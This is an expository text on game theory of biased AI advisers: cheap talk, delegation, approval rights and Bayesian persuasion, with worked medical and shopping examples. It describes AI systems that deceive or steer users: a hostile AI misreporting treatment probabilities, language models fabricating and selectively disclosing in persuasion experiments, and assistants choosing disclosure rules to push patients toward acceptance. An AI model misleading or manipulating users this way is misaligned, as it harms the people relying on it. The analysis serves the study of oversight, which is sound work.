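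Now suppose she gets a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. If the state is 0 and the expert claims that it isn't, her signal will probably still be 0. His claim and her signal are consistent only if the state is 1/2, so she chooses 1/2. That is much closer to 1/3 than 3/4 was, and the expert's expected loss from lying is now 0.050, compared with 0.111 from telling the truth. He can no longer credibly report anything. She has only her own signal to go on, and her expected loss rises to 6/85, or 0.071.

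Free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone choosing alone. But this human would be better off if she could credibly promise not to look at her private information. The expert would not believe the promise, because he knows she gains by looking once he has spoken.

Moreno de Barreda's result is consistent with Chiba and Hori's. In both models, the human's private knowledge exposes the adviser to risk, which improves the advice. The information effect, which can worsen advice, appears only when her knowledge overlaps with the adviser's. So a user who understands her own values better should get better advice from a biased assistant, while one who does a little research into the facts may get worse advice. A user who does enough research to learn the state doesn't need the assistant.

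### An adviser who knows less

Limiting what the assistant knows can work better than adding to what the human knows. In *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*, Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024) give the example of an art seller whose piece is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or a bad fake. If there is no sale, the seller and the buyer both get 0. If there is a sale, they get the following payoffs.

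| The piece is | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| an original | 1 | 1 |
| a good fake | 1 | −5 |
| a bad fake | −5 | −5 |

The seller loses from selling a bad fake because somebody will eventually notice and her reputation will suffer. If she can tell originals, good fakes and bad fakes apart, she will recommend good fakes as strongly as originals. A buyer who trusted her would lose 2 on average on each piece she recommended, so he never buys, and both get 0.

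If she knows only whether the piece is a fake, selling a fake gives her either +1 or −5. She loses 2 on average, so she no longer wants to do it. She can then say honestly which pieces are originals, the buyer believes her, and each of them gets 1/3. Arieli and colleagues prove that when the listener has only two possible actions, restricting the adviser's information in a way that benefits the adviser never hurts the listener. They also give a fast method for finding the best restriction.

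Garber and colleagues proved that giving either side more information never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach when they share the same aims. More information can lower that payoff if the assistant is biased. In this example, the information worth withholding is what tells the seller which lies are safe. Similarly, a company that wants customers to trust its sales assistant might keep it from learning which customers are unlikely to complain.

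### Comparing two things instead of praising one

An assistant with a strong bias cannot credibly describe a single quantity, but it may still be able to compare two credibly. Chakraborty and Harbaugh make this argument in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*. They assume the expert wants the listener to hold certain opinions regardless of the truth, as when a salesman wants every product to seem good.

In their example, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It wants its audience to think both are serious. The audience would learn nothing if the network called a scandal serious, because it would always say so. But suppose the network cares equally about the two and says only which is worse. The audience then estimates the worse one at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. These estimates add up to 1 whichever scandal the network names, so it has no reason to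 lie.

If the network has a partisan bias and cares four times as much about the first scandal, a plain comparison no longer works, because it would always name the first. The audience can allow for this by reading its statements differently. In equilibrium, the network plays up the second scandal whenever

x₂ > 0.5 + 0.36 × (x₁ − 0.5)

where x₁ and x₂ are how serious the two really are. If they rate 0.9 and 0.7, it plays up the second even though the first is worse. The audience understands this and revises its opinions as follows.

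| The network plays up | First scandal | Second scandal | Network's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| the second | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

The audience barely responds when the network praises its favourite subject, but responds strongly when the network draws attention to the other one. These two effects cancel out for the network, so it has no incentive to lie about which side of the line the truth is on.

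Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that such a line always exists, however lopsided the bias. Turning the line halfway around the middle of the square of possible states swaps the two messages, so the message that gave the network the higher payoff at the start now gives the lower one. At some point during the turn, the two payoffs must be equal. When the network's payoff is a weighted sum, as it is here, it can make finer and finer comparisons. With N subjects, it can reveal almost everything except one dimension, roughly its overall level of enthusiasm.

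A single listener always gains from these comparisons. The speaker also gains if it would rather the listener think very well of one option than moderately well of both. A shop has this preference when the customer will buy only one of its products. Ranking one laptop above another lowers the customer's opinion of the second, but it makes a sale more likely.

The listener has to know the speaker's aims, though. If the audience thought the network cared equally about both scandals, the network would always name the first. An assistant's commissions are therefore worth disclosing even when they are very large, because a user who knows them can still learn from its comparisons. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the result still holds when their assumptions are slightly off, such as when the speaker cares a little about the truth or there is a small chance that it has other aims.

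### What people do

Laboratory tests support the main prediction, that people reveal less as their interests diverge, but people also reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) paired students at UCLA. One player, the sender, saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the other a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. She earned the most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned the most if she chose a number that exceeded it by an amount both players knew.

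| Gap | Correlation of number and message: predicted | actual | Receiver's average points: predicted | actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

With a gap of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling. The messages were still informative, but the receivers didn't benefit from them. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have expected 71.6 points, about 6 more than the receivers earned. They trusted the messages too much. When the message was 5, for instance, the secret number averaged 3.25. Receivers could have beaten 71.6 by interpreting the messages correctly, but most missed this opportunity. There was no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants.

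People might reveal too much because they dislike lying, or because they reason only a step or two ahead. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*. Participants played in teams of two, and each explained to their teammate what they expected the other side to do and why. The sender saw one of two colours, and in equilibrium the receiver could learn nothing and would earn 50 points. Receivers averaged 57.6 points, so the extra honesty helped them in this game.

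Most of the truthful senders told the truth because they expected the receiver to respond in a way that made honesty give them a higher payoff. Few senders expected receivers to play the equilibrium strategy. Receivers most often took messages at face value, and the senders' most common messages were the best reply to that. Honesty in a separate task with no opponent was a poor predictor of honesty in the game. This makes it risky to rely on an adviser's good character, since an adviser that is honest for the payoff may stop once it expects listeners to respond differently.

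### What language models do

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models as advisers. Each model received the state, the bias and both payoff rules, then sent one short message. The experiment covered 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how much of the available information the messages carried, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full disclosure. It omits Llama 3.3, which broke the format rules too often.

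| Bias b | Finest equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models reported the true state s plus their bias b instead of using intervals. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of s + b. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

A reader who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. Even one who believes every number does better than she would in equilibrium. At b = 0.12 she overshoots by 0.12 every time and loses 0.0144, whereas a perfectly rational human facing a perfectly strategic assistant would lose 0.0352. But s + b is also the best message for a selfish adviser to send to someone who will take it at face value, so the models' messages, though informative, are not evidence of good intentions. Cai and Wang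 found human senders who play this way and classed them as liars.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models could play the equilibrium if prompted. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered a textbook formula instead of deriving it. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, seems to have done more than insert the given number into a formula, because when that number was impossible, it sometimes ignored the instruction and used the true intervals.

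None of the models played this way without the hint. The "human" in the experiment was a statistical program that was fitted to each model's messages and learned to subtract the bias, so being vague would only have added to the adviser's loss. The experiment therefore can't show what these models would do when vagueness benefits the adviser.

Other experiments are less reassuring. In *Verification Required* (2026), language models tried to persuade other language models in a game that allowed false claims. One sender did well in a small version of the game by fabricating and exaggerating heavily, but did worse in a large version, where receivers caught it more often. A disclosure rule stopped most of the fabrication, but the sender switched to mentioning only favourable facts. As the messages became less reliable, the receiver grew more pessimistic about everything it was told.

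Cheap talk can also be about intentions instead of facts. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small open-weight models play simple repeated games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. They report that the messages cut the rate at which models switched actions between rounds from 64 to 19 percent, and that average payoffs rose. But neither player had private information about the game.

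## Handing the decision to the assistant

The patient who gets only vague advice from a biased assistant could instead let it choose the dose, which is called *delegation*. The assistant always favors a higher dose than is good for her, but if this bias is small, she can do much better by delegating than by listening to its advice and then deciding.

### Why a biased choice can beat biased advice

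In the dose example with a bias of 5 milligrams, her expected loss is 0.0159 if she listens to the assistant and then chooses the dose herself. If the assistant chooses for her, she always takes 5 milligrams too much, but her loss is only (1/20)² = 0.0025. The assistant also does better, because she takes exactly its preferred dose.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that delegation beats advice whenever the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decider's uncertainty. This is because a small bias damages advice much more than it damages a choice. When the bias b is small, the loss from taking advice is about b/3, while the loss from delegating is b², so the loss from delegating falls faster as b shrinks.

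| Bias b | Listening | Delegating | Delegating with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

Full delegation is better until b reaches about 0.29, where her loss from delegating, b², equals the 1/12 she loses by choosing 50 milligrams with no advice. When b is between 0.25 and 0.29, she should hand the decision to the assistant even though she couldn't believe its advice.

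The last column shows her loss if she lets the assistant choose any dose up to a limit. The best limit is 1 − b, which gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3. With a bias of 25 milligrams, she forbids doses above 75. She will take too little when the right dose is above 75, but she avoids many of the overdoses. At b = 1/2 the best limit is 50 milligrams, and the assistant always chooses it, so she does no better than if she decided alone.

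People don't delegate as readily as the theory recommends. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (2026), Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a laboratory game in which a manager needs one of three projects and only the worker knows which of four possible states they are in. In three of the states, both want the same project. In the fourth, the manager earns most from project A and the worker from project C. If the chance of this conflict is 20 percent, giving the worker a free choice is worth 76.7 points to the manager and forbidding C is worth 66.7. If the chance is 40 percent, the free choice is worth 60 and forbidding C is worth 70.

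Managers who delegated tightened the limits as conflict became more likely. But the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether managers delegated, and many kept the decision and asked workers for advice. This was more reasonable than it looks, because the advice was better than in the simplest equilibria. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it mainly in the conflict state.

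### When each side knows half

So far, the patient has known nothing that the assistant didn't. Suppose instead her ideal dose is again s + θ, where s is the assistant's information and θ is her own private adjustment. Both are uniform between 0 and 1, and the bias is still 1/20.

If she delegates without telling the assistant anything about θ, it assumes the average, 1/2, and adds its bias, so she loses 1/12 + 1/400 = 0.0858. She could tell it θ first, but it will add 0.05 to whatever it concludes, so she has a reason to understate θ. Her messages become coarse for the same reason that the assistant's did, except that the longest interval is at the bottom. She can credibly say only whether θ is below 0.533, between 0.533 and 0.867, or above 0.867. Her loss is then 0.0184, of which 0.0159 comes from the assistant's remaining uncertainty about θ and 0.0025 from its bias.

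If the human keeps the decision and listens to the assistant, she loses only 0.0159. Whoever decides has to learn from the other's coarse messages, but when the assistant decides, its bias also hurts her.

This changes if the assistant knows much more than she does. Let s range from 0 to 4 while θ still ranges from 0 to 1.

| Protocol | s between 0 and 1 | s between 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate without speaking | 0.0858 | 0.0858 |
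| Delegate after she speaks | 0.0184 | 0.0184 |
| Keep the decision and listen | 0.0159 | 0.066 |

The assistant now divides its range into six intervals, but most of them are longer than before. Its extra knowledge does no harm when the assistant makes the choice, so the human should speak first and then let it decide. If she delegates without speaking, she does worse than she would by listening to the assistant, even though its information covers four times the range of hers.

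For small biases there is a simple rule of thumb. If s has a range of R and θ a range of T, listening costs her about bR/3, and delegating after she speaks costs about bT/3 + b². Delegation is therefore better when

R > T + 3b

With b = 1/20, the assistant's information has to range only about 0.15 more widely than hers. Harris and Raviv (2005), in *Allocation of Decision-making Authority*, reached the corresponding result for a company. In their model, a chief executive and a division manager each know something about the best size for an investment, and the manager prefers a large division. The chief executive is more likely to delegate when the manager's information matters more, and less likely when her own does. Deimen (2023) finds a similar pattern between two divisions of an organisation, where it may be better to let the better-informed division decide even if less of the payoff depends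 on that division.

Harris and Raviv also found that a more biased manager may get more authority. The same can happen in the dose example if s ranges from 0 to 1.3. At b = 0.085, the patient loses 0.0349 by listening and 0.0353 by delegating after she speaks, so she keeps the decision. At b = 0.10, the losses are 0.0423 and 0.0408, so she delegates. *Allocation of Decision-Making Authority* explains that a larger bias makes the manager's choice worse, but it can do even more harm to what he reports when the boss keeps the decision. In Dessein's model, where only one side has private information, more bias never leads to more delegation. The patient is still worse off with the more biased assistant, since both losses are higher.

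### An AI that may be loyal or hostile

All these calculations assume that she knows the bias. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider someone who doesn't know whether an AI's goal is to help her or to do as much damage as it can. She must decide which patients in a population should get a risky treatment. Each patient who needs the treatment and gets it adds 1 to her payoff, each who gets it needlessly subtracts 1, and untreated patients count as 0.

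A doctor knows from past data what share of patients need the treatment. She gives the AI one more attribute of each patient, such as a pattern in their heartbeat, without knowing how it relates to need. The AI knows the true relationship and reports how likely patients with each value of the attribute are to need treatment. She treats everyone whose reported chance is at least one half, so the AI controls her decisions through its report even though she makes them herself.

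She can reject reports that contradict what she already knows. Suppose she knows that 40 percent of patients need treatment, and the attribute splits them into groups of 40 and 60 percent. A report that nine in ten of the larger group need treatment must be false, because those patients alone would make up 54 percent of the total. But suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. If a loyal AI reports this, she gets 0.4. A hostile AI can instead report a chance of two thirds in the larger group and zero in the smaller, which she can't reject because two thirds of 60 percent matches the 40 percent she knows. She then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

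She can protect herself by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients. If it picks out just under 20 percent, the AI can no longer persuade her to treat the others, because they make up more than 80 percent of the population and fewer than half of them would need treatment even if they included every patient in need. The AI can then affect only the small group, so the best case is 0.2 and the worst is −0.2. With no attribute, she treats nobody and gets 0.

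Her best choice depends on how likely she thinks the AI is to be hostile. If she weights the best and worst cases by these probabilities, she should use the 40 percent attribute when the chance of hostility is below one third, use the 20 percent attribute when it is between one third and one half, and tell the AI nothing when it is above one half.

Fudenberg and Liang apply this to cardiac ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that doctors now recommend based on age, arrhythmia burden and a few other measures. In their example, 65 percent of one subgroup of patients need it and 52 percent of another do. Without the AI, the hospital would treat everyone, because most patients in both subgroups need the treatment. The AI influences the decision by persuading the hospital not to treat some patients.

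| Need in subgroup | Share the attribute singles out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | none | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 65% | just under 30% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 65% | 35% | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| 52% | none | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 52% | just under 4% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 52% | 48% | 0.52 | −0.48 |

In the first subgroup, singling out 35 percent of patients instead of 30 raises the best case by only 0.05 but lowers the worst by 0.35. The hospital should therefore cut back there once the chance of hostility passes 12.5 percent. In the second subgroup, cutting back gives up nearly all of the possible gain, so it is worthwhile only when that chance exceeds about 48 percent. Above 50 percent, the hospital should stop using the AI in both subgroups.

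These thresholds give the AI too much influence, because the best case assumes both that it is loyal and that the attribute predicts need perfectly. Suppose the attribute in the 40/60 example has nothing to do with need. A loyal AI then adds nothing, but a hostile one can still report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment. She loses 0.12 by treating that group, because only 40 percent of them need it. Someone who doubts that the attribute predicts need should give the AI less influence than the thresholds allow.

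She can do better if she knows something about what the attribute could reveal. For example, a heartbeat pattern might prove that a patient needs an ablation but could never prove that a patient doesn't. Suppose 25 percent of patients need treatment and the AI is as likely to be hostile as loyal. In the basic model, she gains nothing on average by using the AI. But if she can find an attribute that leaves every patient with at least a 13 percent chance of needing treatment, it is worth letting the AI single out 13 percent of them. The best case is then 0.134, and the worst is only −0.098 because even a hostile AI can't fill the group with patients who don't need treatment.

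### A shortlist or a purchase

An AI with no hostile aims can still leave someone worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) compares a shopping assistant that recommends two products with an agent that picks one and asks the shopper to approve the purchase. Both have exact information about how much she cares about quality, and neither favours products that earn the shop a commission.

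In this model, shoppers comparing two products give full weight to either price or quality, whichever differs more in proportion, and less weight to the other. Sellers know about this bias and set their prices accordingly.

Suppose products A, B and C have 30, 12 and 10 points of quality. Shoppers value each point at between 0 and 10 dollars, and they discount quality by a quarter when price stands out. The shop normally shows only A and C, but the AI can also find B elsewhere. Guo and colleagues' formulas give the following prices and outcomes. "Gain" is a product's true value to the shopper minus its price.

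| | No AI | Shortlist of two | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A | $81.82 | $69.64 | $92.86 |
| Price of B | not shown | $4.29 | $5.71 |
| Price of C | $13.64 | $1.79 | $2.38 |
| A shopper at $4.70 per point buys | A | B | B |
| Her gain | $59.18 | $52.11 | $50.69 |
| Average gain of all shoppers | $79.34 | $91.06 | $78.54 |

With the shortlist, a shopper who values quality at 4.70 dollars a point would gain 71.36 dollars from A and 52.11 from B, so the assistant correctly ranks A first and B second. But A costs sixteen times as much as B and has only two and a half times the quality. Because price stands out, she gives quality less weight, and B looks better to her by about two dollars. She picks B and ends up 7 dollars worse off than without AI, even though A has become cheaper and is at the top of her list. About 3 percent of shoppers in this example are in her position.

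Guo and colleagues call this the *alignment paradox*. It depends on the assistant ranking products one by one, without accounting for how she will compare them. If it had shown her C beside A at the same prices, she would have bought A. An assistant that predicted her choice could therefore serve her better by showing a less accurate shortlist, though sellers might then change their prices again.

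At the shortlist prices, an agent would buy A for her, and she would gain the full 71.36 dollars. But the sellers know that the agent gives quality its full weight, so they can charge more for it. The price of A rises to 92.86 dollars, B becomes the better buy, and she does worse than with the shortlist. The average shopper also does slightly worse than with no AI, because the shoppers' focus on price keeps prices down for everyone, even though it distorts their own choices.

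Delegation helps when the AI brings in a good enough rival. If B has 20 points of quality instead of 12, competition holds down the price of A, and the average gain under the agent rises to 102 dollars. The average gain under the shortlist is higher still, at 112 dollars. But in the cases Guo and colleagues could solve, a shop that can choose which products to host never earns less from the agent than from the shortlist. A shop that offers to choose for its customers may therefore be doing so for its own benefit, even if its agent picks honestly.

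### Repeated decisions and the right to refuse

These models cover a single decision or a single round of pricing. Someone who delegates every day may stop learning about the options and lose the ability to notice when the assistant goes wrong. If an update raised the assistant's bias from 5 milligrams to 30, delegation would become worse than choosing 50 milligrams every time. One independent check would reveal the change, but the patient would have to know how to do it and remember to.

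Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated use for future work, but their example suggests that it would expose some lies more easily than others. Suppose the AI reports that two thirds of a group need treatment, but the first five patients treated get no benefit. If the report were honest, the chance of this would be 1 in 243, so a hostile AI that lied this way would soon be caught. But it could report that 40 percent of both groups need treatment. The human would then treat nobody, and untreated patients can't show her that the treatment would have worked. To discover the lie, she would have to treat a few patients against the advice.

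The obvious remedy is a right to approve each decision, but its effect depends on what she can do instead. Suppose the assistant proposes a dose, and she can only accept it or take a standard 50 milligrams. When the right dose is between 45 and 55, she would rather have 50 than a dose that is 5 too high. She therefore has reason to refuse proposals slightly above 50. In one equilibrium, she takes 50 in all these cases. When the right dose is between 55 and 65, the assistant has to propose 70 to get her to accept anything above 50. For any other right dose, she takes 5 milligrams too much, as before.

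| Her rights | Loss with a bias of 5 mg | Loss with a bias of 30 mg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.0900 |
| Accept the proposal or take 50 mg | 0.0032 | 0.0687 |
| Change the dose as she likes | 0.0159 | 0.0833 |

The right to refuse makes her slightly worse off when the bias is small, but protects her from the worst overdoses when it is large. This agrees with Dessein's finding that keeping a veto usually makes the decider worse off unless the conflict is extreme. When the bias is small, the right to change the dose hurts her much more than the right to refuse, because it turns the assistant's proposal back into vague advice. Delegation therefore works only if she can resist correcting a choice she knows is slightly wrong.

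For yes-or-no decisions, requiring the human's approval may be no worse than delegation. Suppose a treatment's benefit is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the assistant recommends it whenever the benefit is above −0.1. The treatments it recommends have an average benefit of 0.45, so she approves them all, and the result is the same as under delegation. If she also knows something the assistant doesn't, such as how much she dreads the side effects, she can refuse treatments that don't suit her.

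The assistant can also learn what she wants from her refusals. When she delegated without speaking, nearly all of her 0.0858 loss came from the assistant's ignorance of θ. If θ stays the same across decisions, three honest yes-or-no answers that each halve its possible range would cut her loss on later decisions to 0.0038. She still has a reason to understate θ, since she knows the assistant will overshoot, but with a bias this small she has much more to gain by letting the assistant learn θ.

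Approval does little to help the human find a better option that the assistant didn't propose. In the file deletion game, she couldn't see which kind of code she was given, so she sometimes approved code that was bound to fail. The shopper has a similar problem, since she can compare the agent's choice only with buying nothing. If the agent picked B when A was better, B would still be worth more than its price, and she would approve it. Showing her the runner-up would let her check the agent's work, but it would also bring back the side-by-side comparison that misled her.

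## Bayesian persuasion by an assistant that chooses what the human learns

A right to approve each decision protects the human less if the assistant also controls what she knows when she approves. It might choose which tests to run, which studies to summarise, or how readily to call a treatment promising. Suppose it can commit to a disclosure rule before it learns the facts, and she knows the rule. Choosing such a rule to steer her is *Bayesian persuasion*. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this can work even on a listener who updates her beliefs correctly and knows exactly what the other side is trying to do, and that the listener sometimes gains nothing from what she is told.

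### One treatment and a rule fixed in advance

"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, but the same numbers fit a medical decision. A patient is deciding whether to accept a treatment, and she and her AI assistant both know that it works for 30 percent of patients like her. This shared starting belief is their *common prior*. She accepts the treatment if she thinks it has at least a 50 percent chance of working. The assistant wants her to accept it whether or not it would work for her.

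First, the assistant announces how often it will recommend the treatment if the treatment works for her and how often if it doesn't. Then it learns whether the treatment works for her and sends a message according to this rule. She works out the new probability that the treatment works, her *posterior*, and decides.

If the assistant says nothing, she refuses. If it always tells the truth, she accepts 30 percent of the time. It can raise that rate by recommending the treatment whenever it would work and 3/7 of the time when it wouldn't.

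| Out of 100 patients | Assistant recommends it | Assistant advises against it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment works | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment fails | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 patients who get a recommendation will benefit, which is just enough to make them accept. So 60 percent accept, even though everyone knows the treatment fails for 70 percent.

She gains nothing from this advice. Suppose a treatment that works is worth 1 to her and the burden of having it is 0.5, which is why she needs an even chance that it works. Accepting after a recommendation is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as refusing. If the assistant had told her the truth, she would have gained 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on average. She doesn't lose either, because someone who understands the rule can always ignore the advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people, those people are probably not fully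 rational. A naive reader of the kind Guo and Spiess describe can lose. If she takes every recommendation at face value, the assistant will recommend the treatment to everyone, and she will lose 0.2 on average.

The assistant is still tempted to recommend the treatment to a rational patient after learning that it will fail. If she suspected that it was free to do so, she would ignore its recommendations and refuse every time. Commitment therefore benefits the assistant greatly, by raising acceptance from zero to 60 percent, but does not benefit the patient.

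### The concave envelope

Kamenica and Gentzkow found the best rule by looking at beliefs instead of messages. A rule can raise or lower her belief, but her posteriors must average out to the prior. Here her posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior. They proved that this is the only restriction, so any distribution of posteriors with the right average can be produced by some rule.

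The best rule can be found from a graph of the assistant's expected payoff v(p) against her belief p. In the treatment example, v is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. If a rule leads to two beliefs, the assistant's expected payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The highest payoff it can reach from any prior is the height there of the *concave envelope*, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the graph. In this example, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as her belief goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the acceptance rate found above. The best rule produces the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping line, 0 and 0.5.

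If the graph of v bends upwards everywhere (v is convex), a line between any two of its points lies above it, so the assistant should tell the whole truth, which spreads her beliefs as far as possible. If the graph bends downwards everywhere (v is concave), the assistant should say nothing.

The best rule depends on r, the threshold at which she accepts. For any known r above 0.3, the assistant can get her to accept with probability 0.3/r.

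| Her threshold | Recommends a treatment that fails | She accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% of the time | 75% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 33% |

A patient who is nearly willing to accept gets the least reliable advice, because the assistant needs less evidence to persuade her. She is also the patient whose wishes are closest to the assistant's. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that bringing the two sides' aims closer can reduce what the listener learns, whereas in cheap talk it usually increases it.

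In the dose example from the section on cheap talk, the human does much better when the assistant commits to a rule for what it tells her. Whatever the rule, the assistant's expected loss is hers plus the square of its bias, so it does best to tell her the exact dose, however large the bias is.

Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist whose favourite policy depends only partly on the facts. If the policy that is best for society moves by 10 points, the lobbyist's favourite moves in the same direction by a smaller amount. The lobbyist discloses everything if that amount is more than 5 points and nothing if it is less. A constant gap between the two policies does not affect what the lobbyist discloses. An assistant that always wants a slightly higher dose than is best will therefore commit to full disclosure, but one that wants nearly the same dose for everyone will disclose nothing.

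### A threshold she keeps to herself

So far the assistant has known how much convincing she needs. Suppose now that her threshold is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At belief p, the chance that she accepts is p. Since her beliefs average 0.3 under every rule, she accepts 30 percent of the time whatever the assistant does. Full disclosure doesn't lower that rate, so if the assistant cares about her even slightly, it will tell her everything.

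Let r again be the burden of treatment, so that accepting at belief p is worth p − r to her. Without advice, she accepts only if r is below 0.3, which is worth 0.045 on average. With full disclosure, she accepts exactly when the treatment works, which is worth 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 on average. Full disclosure is therefore worth 0.105 to her.

If the assistant learns each patient's threshold, it can tailor its rule. It says nothing to those below 0.3, who accept anyway, and gives everyone else just enough evidence. Acceptance rises to

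0.3 + ∫ (0.3/r) dr = 0.3 + 0.3 × ln(1/0.3) ≈ 0.66

where the integral runs from 0.3 to 1. Her gain falls from 0.105 to zero, because the assistant either tells her nothing or leaves her exactly indifferent.

When thresholds are uniform, v is a straight line, so the assistant is indifferent between telling the truth and staying silent. With other distributions of thresholds, it has a preference. If the share of patients with a threshold below p is p², most are hard to convince, v is convex, and the assistant prefers to tell the truth. If the share is √p, most are easy to convince, v is concave, and the assistant prefers to stay silent.

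| Share with a threshold below p | Accept with no advice | Accept with the truth | Accept with tailored rules | Her payoff with no advice or tailored rules | Her payoff with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 30% | 30% | 66% | 0.045 | 0.150 |
| p² | 9% | 30% | 51% | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| √p | 55% | 30% | 80% | 0.110 | 0.200 |

Keeping her values private therefore protects her if the assistant expects most people to be sceptical, but if it expects them to be easily convinced, it tells her nothing. Her protection depends on the assistant's expectations about the group she belongs to, and her own threshold may be quite different.

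When thresholds cluster in the middle, the best rule mixes the two. If their distribution is a triangle that peaks at 0.5, the assistant recommends the treatment whenever it works and 18 percent of the time when it doesn't, and 35 percent of patients accept. The advice is worth 0.077 to the patient, a little over half of the 0.132 that full disclosure would be worth. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues studied the same problem in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (2017), but with a state that can take any value on a scale. They found that for many common distributions of thresholds, including uniform and bell-shaped ones, the best rule is to reveal the exact state when it is below some cut-off and otherwise to reveal only that it is above.

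They apply this to a government that decides which news outlets may operate. Each outlet praises the government when things are going better than its own standard, and criticises it otherwise. The government does best to close the outlets with the highest standards and leave the rest alone. An assistant that decides which product reviewers a shopper sees could do the same by dropping the strictest ones, and every review she read would still be genuine. Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, gives more general conditions under which a persuader should reveal everything or nothing.

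An assistant may not know the distribution of thresholds. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2023) studies a persuader who knows only the average threshold and prepares for the worst distribution with that average. If the average is 0.5, saying nothing guarantees no acceptances, since every patient might have a threshold of 0.5. Full disclosure guarantees 15 percent acceptance, because half the patients might refuse even a treatment that is certain to work. The best rule guarantees 30 percent. Under this rule, the assistant tells the patient 40 percent of the time that the treatment fails, and otherwise leaves her with a belief that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If thresholds are in fact uniform, she gains 0.055, about half of what full disclosure would give her. So not knowing users' thresholds can lead an assistant to tell them more.

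### Asking for her threshold

If the assistant doesn't know a patient's threshold and asks for it before applying the tailored rule, she has a reason to overstate it. A patient with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing from the advice if she answers honestly. If she says 0.9, she gets the nearly honest advice in the bottom row of the table of thresholds, which is worth 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.13 to her. If she says 1, she gets the whole truth. Every patient would therefore claim a threshold at or near 1, and acceptance would fall back to 30 percent.

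A menu that rewards patients with better information for admitting to a low threshold doesn't help the assistant either. Kolotilin and colleagues proved that when patients choose their answers strategically, no menu does better for the persuader than one well-chosen rule for everybody.

To follow the proof, suppose that after a given answer from the patient, the assistant recommends the treatment with probability q, and that with probability w it both recommends the treatment and the treatment works. Following this advice is worth w − qr to her, which is a straight line in her threshold r. She gives the answer with the highest value at her threshold, so her payoff as a function of r is the maximum of a set of straight lines, which is always a convex curve. This curve can't fall below what she would get with no advice or rise above what she would get with the truth. Kolotilin and colleagues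 show that for every convex curve between these two limits, a single public rule produces it. The steepness of the curve at r is the probability that a patient with that threshold accepts the treatment, so two schemes with the same curve also give the persuader the same payoff.

The theorem applies only if she has just two actions, such as accepting and refusing, and her threshold is independent of the facts. Both sides' payoffs must also increase linearly with the state, or with a common rescaling of it. This condition always holds when there are only two states, as in the treatment example. Finally, the persuader must be able to commit to any rule, and it can't pay her for her answers.

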